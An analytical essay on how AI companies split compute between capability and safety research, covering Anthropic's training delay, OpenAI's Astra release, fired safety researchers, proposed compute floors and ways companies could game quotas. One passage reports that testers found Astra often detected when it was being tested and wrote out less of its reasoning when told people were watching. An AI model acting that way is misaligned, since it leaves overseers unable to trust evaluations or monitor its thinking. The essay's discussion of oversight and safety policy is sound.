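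These are statements of intent, and both essays also explain why the companies continue developing AI. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Those arguments could hold at almost any level of risk, since a more dangerous world also needs stronger defences.

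Tech Trenches, a newsletter, takes a cynical view of Anthropic's delay. Only Anthropic knew the original start date, and it alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. The delay affected a model that Anthropic couldn't have sold for months, and the company kept releasing other products in the meantime. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading on November 19.

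Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before November 30. In its prospectus of October 26, it listed its recent decision to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches complains that the company described the same decision to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. But the early disclosure also helps Anthropic's case. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the company probably did postpone a real training run, and it did so before its shares were on sale.

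Anthropic's share price doesn't settle the matter. A forum post from May, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, described a scenario in which the company lost perhaps $2 billion of its value a day because its safety researchers could no longer vouch for a new model. The post predicted that the company would try the cheapest fixes before it stopped any training. When Amodei announced the actual delay, the shares rose 15.9% in a day. But investors could have read about the delay a month earlier, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. There was also no alarm about a specific model, which was the cause of the losses in the post's scenario.

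Fear of regulation probably explains some of the timing, but the Trump administration opposed a slowdown, as did Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the White House had settled for a document in which six companies promised to "self-police". Amodei was asking for stricter rules than the government wanted, but they would also bind his competitors. A company that expects everyone to soon face a 60-day wait doesn't lose much by starting with 14 days.

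OpenAI's release of Astra is harder to reconcile with a strong response to risk. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, calls the August pause expensive and admirable. It also reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote out much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it in September anyway.

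According to the podcast, rivalry is to blame. OpenAI has stated in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Chen said in September that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier.

Both companies gave up some capability research, and OpenAI moved some compute, which rules out the strictest version of the commercial argument, that visible risks change nothing. But both chose steps that kept them close to the lead, and neither has shown that its safety researchers now have many more chips. Companies seem to respond to risk until doing so might let a rival pull far ahead.

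### Researchers who left

Several safety researchers left during the same months. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the start of October.

Robinson's criticism was mostly about how OpenAI works. He wrote that in three and a half years there, he never knowingly met a colleague with experience in keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted AI companies to hire such people and to plan for mistakes before they happened. Mowshowitz reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct". The OpenAI researcher roon defended the company's practice of releasing models and learning from the results as a massive success.

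Robinson disagreed that more compute would solve alignment. "It's not that we haven't got the resources or we're not trying hard enough," he said in a podcast interview. In his view, nobody knows how to align AI systems, and people need new science before they build much more capable ones. If he's right, moving 5% or 10% of a company's compute to safety would achieve very little by itself, and giving researchers more time could help more.

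In early October OpenAI fired three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a significant breach of trust. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A research manager there told staff that he fully agreed with the three that being able to check a model's reasoning is important.

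Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings without the company's evidence. Either way, losing experienced people can cancel out a gain in compute. Suppose the pace of safety research is proportional to √(researchers × compute), as in the earlier example about staff. If a safety team gets 50% more compute and loses a third of its researchers, it goes no faster than before. Agents could fill some of the gap, but people still choose most of the problems, and an agent is unlikely to resign and publicly describe what it saw.

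### What later disclosures could settle

Companies could answer much of this with records they already have.

| Disclosure | If companies respond to risk | If the steps were mostly for appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for safety research, leaving out monitoring | The number rises and stays up once large training runs restart | Monitoring accounts for nearly all of the increase |
| What the chips did during each pause | Many of them ran safety experiments | Nearly all of them ran other capability experiments |
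| Anthropic's reasons for starting its January training run | The company sets out its tests and shows that it passed them | Training starts and nobody outside learns what improved |
| What happens when a rival releases a better model | Pauses and waiting periods continue | Companies shorten them or add exceptions |
| Dates of staff warnings and of the company's response | Compute moves soon after the warning | Compute moves only after the public finds out |

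The number of chips used for safety would be a more useful measure than safety's share of research compute. Anthropic has delayed a very large training run, and until it starts, safety's share will rise even if safety teams get no extra compute. Comparing the 6% Anthropic measured in July with a figure from after the run starts would therefore be fairer than comparing it with one from December.

Outside evaluators may help answer some of these questions. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish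 what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

These first assessments focus on whether models could work against the company and whether its safeguards would catch them. They could show that OpenAI's new monitoring works, but the published plans don't commit OpenAI to showing the evaluators how it divides its chips between capabilities and safety research.

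## What would change the split, and who would pay?

On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have internal teams check that the controls work, let independent auditors assess them, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and sounding optimistic.

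Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research. The bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) don't seem to either. The Frontier Act would make AI developers undergo audits and let the commerce secretary restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence. A company that feared a suspension would have a reason to fund research that prevents one, but it would still decide how to divide its chips between capabilities and safety.

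### Budgets, floors and outside money

The best-known target for spending on safety and ethical use is at least a third of AI research and development budgets. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to meet it. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

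Their long list of eligible work includes interpretability and honesty, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against AI-enabled attacks. A company could fill much of its third with work that customers and regulators already push it to do. The request also doesn't change the incentives, since a company that complied alone would bear the whole cost. Bengio and colleagues therefore combine it with two measures that would make neglecting safety more expensive: legal liability for foreseeable harm and a duty on developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptable.

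The AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government set minimum compute shares. In its example, each leading company would have to use at least 70% of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

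These floors would make all the leading US companies slow down together, so none would fall behind another by complying. Most of the compute taken from capability research would go to paying customers, so the rule would cost companies much less than an order to leave chips idle. The group came up with the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It suggests starting with a pilot that requires only 5% to 20% for safety. Anthropic already uses roughly 4.4% of its total compute for safety research, so a 5% floor would require little extra compute, but the company would have to publish far more of its findings.

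A milder option is to publish the accounts without setting a minimum. If companies disclosed how they divide their compute and outsiders checked the figures, customers, recruits and lawmakers could reward the companies that did more safety research. Larsen and Dean designed their accounts mainly to verify a slowdown. In their example, capability research falls from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, so about 70% of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers.

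Disclosure works only through reputation, and some readers of the disclosures may want less safety research. An investor, for example, could see a high safety share as wasted money. Companies would also first have to set up accounts that separate safety research from capabilities research. Gan notes that Anthropic, according to its prospectus, plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

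Safety researchers could also get better models instead of more chips. Anthropic does this on a small scale by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research, ideally with exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. Capability researchers might then have to work with much weaker agents than safety researchers, since the Claude model that sped up training code 52-fold came only eleven months after the one that sped it up threefold. But this would give companies a strong reason to label projects as safety research. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

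Cheaper access would help researchers outside the companies. Anthropic took in nearly seven dollars for each dollar it spent serving customers in the first half of 2026, so giving away a million dollars' worth of usage would cost it about $150,000 if it had idle chips. If customers were waiting for capacity, it would give up close to a million dollars in revenue.

A government that paid for this usage would remove that conflict by making safety research a source of revenue. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments could offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a future product if it meets a set standard. These would suit problems with good tests, such as the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic's agents worked on. Such a contract would be hard to write for a failure that nobody has seen. Gan mentions a proposal by the economist Charles Jones to consider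 funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The tax would make compute more expensive for safety teams too, so most of the benefit would have to come from how the government spent the money.

Publicly funded teams may do research that companies would otherwise have paid for, and they usually can't study a model before its release unless the company lets them. Compute outside the companies is therefore most useful for long-term alignment research, which has little commercial appeal and can often use older models.

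### Should customers or capability researchers give up the compute?

Most of these proposals take compute from another use, and Gan asks which use that should be. Safety researchers get the same number of chips whether a company takes them from customers or from capability research, but the side effects differ.

Taking chips from capability research slows it, which gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In Gan's baseline, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research therefore removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff, when capability research is finished and its chips can be used for other things.

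How much that second delay hurts customers depends on how many of those chips they could use. If they could use all the compute that capability research frees at the end, their share of total compute would jump from 45% to 95%, and they would lose a lot with each month of delay. In that case, they would lose less if the extra safety compute came from their share during the takeoff. If they could use none of the freed compute, perhaps because the company built those chips for training, a delay would only make them wait longer for the better models, and the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

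If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff, taking compute for safety from them removes more danger per unit of service they lose than taking it from capability research. Below that break-even point, taking it from capability research removes more. Gan measures services with an index of their value to customers, so the result doesn't show who loses money.

This threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The last column of the table assumes that customers could use all the compute that capability research frees.

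| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Compute elasticity of 0.3 for capability research | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Compute elasticity of 1 for capability research | 41.1% | Customers |
| Three-quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% | Customers |
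| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% | Capability research |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Customers |

A company with most of its compute in capability research loses little speed when it gives up a percentage point of that compute, so research becomes the better place to take it from. A low elasticity has the same effect. If safety researchers learn mostly from experience that needs no extra chips, time helps them more than compute does, which also favours slowing down. The more compute customers have already lost, the more they miss the next unit. The threshold also rises if customers' first units of compute are worth much more to them than their last. A threshold above 100% means capability research should give up the compute, however much customers could use.

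Gan uses Anthropic's accounts to decide which case is closest to reality. With the other assumptions unchanged, capability research is always the cheaper source of safety compute if it has more than 64% of total compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers, even though those customers wanted more compute. Gan infers that Anthropic keeps some chips for research when it could rent them to customers at a profit, partly to stay ahead of its rivals. A regulator who cared about catastrophe would therefore take safety compute from that research before rationing customers any further.

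The conclusion holds by a narrow margin. The 73% also includes free users, safety research and the company's other internal uses. If these took up more than nine points, capability research would have less than 64% and the conclusion could change. Safety research alone probably takes up 4.4 points. The figure in Anthropic's 2025 accounts was 62%, which favoured taking the compute from customers if they could use all the compute that research later freed.

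Gan also calculates how much this compute could reduce the probability of catastrophe. Under the best rule that takes all of the compute from customers, safety research's share of total compute starts at more than a third and falls to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the end point. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no capability is delayed. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it falls to 14%.

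Both starting probabilities and the productivity of safety research are assumptions. The fall in risk follows from these assumptions, so it isn't evidence that more safety compute would work. The fall also depends on the danger ending with the takeoff. When Gan lets the danger continue, a constant safety share that costs customers just as much leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

The timing of safety research matters even if the percentages don't mean much. A constant safety share of 14.8% costs customers the same amount but lowers the risk only from 75% to 58%, because it produces less of the safety knowledge early. In Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings, a company goes further and puts all its compute into safety research before it continues with capabilities. If compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow its original capability schedule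 with an eighth of its compute instead of half. On the same assumptions about productivity, the cheapest version starts with 7.5 months of safety research and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years' services.

### How a required share can fail

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. A new law requires 15% of total compute to go to safety research, and the company decides not to reduce the compute it uses for customers. To comply, it would need to move 10 units from capability research to safety research.

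But 8 units of its capability research train coding agents to follow instructions and report their results accurately. The company renames this project "agent honesty", counts it as safety research and moves only 2 units. The table shows how this affects the pace of both kinds of research, assuming a compute elasticity of 0.5. The last row assumes that auditors limit the relabelling to 6 units, in line with the 6% error that Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could achieve.

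| | Actual capability compute | Actual safety compute | Safety compute in the accounts | Capability pace | Safety pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 50 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Full compliance | 40 | 15 | 15 | −11% | +73% |
| 8 units relabelled | 48 | 7 | 15 | −2% | +18% |
| 6 units relabelled | 46 | 9 | 15 | −4% | +34% |

In the third row, the company reports that it has tripled its safety compute, but safety research goes only 18% faster. Agents that report accurately are safer, so the example is a little unfair to the company, and an auditor would find it hard to object to the reported increase.

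The AI Futures Project wants to require companies to publish the research they label as safety, which would make it unprofitable to pass off capability research as safety work. A company that did so would pay for all the compute and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the research, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

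However, safety researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's real code and methods if they have to publish them, which may make their work less relevant to the models that matter. The group would let companies withhold material such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors could see the complete records. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to about 25% once the rules worked.

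Companies could also relabel capability work as serving customers. To get around a rule that at least 70% of compute go to customers, a company could sell compute to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The company could also train its next model on records of its customers' activity. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices.

A strict enough definition could close many of these loopholes but might weaken the incentive to do safety research. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if auditors can't agree on borderline cases, it might be easier to count even narrow safety work as capability work. Under a cap on capability compute, safety researchers would then compete with capability researchers for the same limited compute, and the company would still have commercial reasons to favour capabilities.

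Even when a company labels all its research honestly, spillover from safety research weakens the limit on capability research. In modelling its floors, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute used for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used for capability research. That would double the 5% the rule allows. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, capabilities would advance 41% faster than with the permitted 5% alone.

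Gan finds that the most important thing for a regulator to know in advance is whether safety research also advances capabilities, an effect called spillover. In this exercise, the regulator has to choose fixed compute shares without knowing which of 13 accounts of safety research is true. Not knowing how productive safety research is makes very little difference to the choice, but not knowing whether there is spillover can leave the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be under the best informed choice. Spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less, and a regulator who knew this could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers.

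A company can also fill its quota with work of little value. It could have its agents run thousands of slightly different versions of an old experiment, publish them all and pass the audit. Publication makes it pointless to hide capability research in the quota, but it doesn't make anyone do good safety research. If the company in the example complied by wasting all 10 units, capability research would still go 11% slower and safety research would go no faster. Letting companies donate compute may help, since an outside group with its own research plan has no reason to waste it.

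Companies could also exploit the choice of denominator. In the example, 15% of total compute is 15 units, but 15% of research compute is only 8.25. If the law used research compute, the company could comply without adding any safety research. It could reclassify 22 units of model training as product development, which would cut its research compute from 55 units to 33. Its 5 units of safety research would then be 15% of its research compute. If the law instead required a share of the research budget, a company could meet it by spending on salaries and give its new safety staff hardly any chips. A share of the compute a company has on a particular day would soon be tiny relative to its growing total, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge showed.

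The most common objection to any slowdown is that rivals not bound by it would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely. It would take that long because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods, so a US slowdown would slow them too.

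The proposed floors could use up that year. On Gan's assumptions about growing compute, cutting capability research from 50% of total compute to 5% would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months, a delay of 15 months. If spillover from safety research is worth another 5%, the takeoff would last about 28 months, a delay of 10 months. The AI Futures Project would let US companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead, but the floors would then stop protecting anyone. An agreement with China would allow a much longer delay. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its existing AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

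### The case against quotas

Companies probably know better than a regulator which safety research is useful. They see their models' failures first, and they can tell whether a team needs chips, better tests or more time. Bengio and colleagues, who want far more safety spending, write that companies can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more compute, and that some of these problems may need breakthroughs. A compute quota for safety research could push a company to run experiments when it ought to hire people or delay a release. The same quota would also apply to companies with very different models and risks.

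Companies' knowledge of their own models is a better argument against telling them which safety research to do than against requiring a minimum amount. That knowledge doesn't give them a reason to protect people who will never be their customers. OpenAI's managers knew more about the Superalignment team's work than anyone outside the company, but they also had the strongest commercial reasons to refuse the team chips.

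Slowing capability research also harms everyone who would have benefited from better AI. Bengio and colleagues think that well-managed AI could help cure diseases and raise living standards, and people who are ill now can't wait indefinitely. Gan counts delay only as a loss of services to AI customers, which may leave out much of the value of a medical discovery. The AI Futures Project's floors would reduce the loss by giving customers far more access to existing models, but that wouldn't help patients who need a cure that only a better model could find.

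Slowing capability research can increase the danger, because people spend longer living with models that are powerful but not yet safe while safety researchers learn. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs this added danger. But if safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, the slowdown would add more danger than it removed. The case for a slowdown is therefore weakest if safety research is as short of ideas as the sceptics believe.

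Fixed shares also slow companies down at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project admits that a constant limit on capability compute causes most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better agents can help with alignment. Gan's advice to do safety research early is compatible with this, because a company can take the compute for that research from customers without slowing capabilities.

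The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a ceiling such as 1% a month, by whatever means it chose. Safety research would then have commercial value, because a company that made its models safer could advance faster. According to Gan's companion paper, the delay under a ceiling is uncertain, whereas compute shares make the schedule predictable but leave the risk uncertain.

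However, an assessor would have to judge how likely a disaster is, which is harder than an auditor's task of counting chips. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a risk ceiling would encourage enough long-term alignment research, since a company could comply by keeping this month's risk low.
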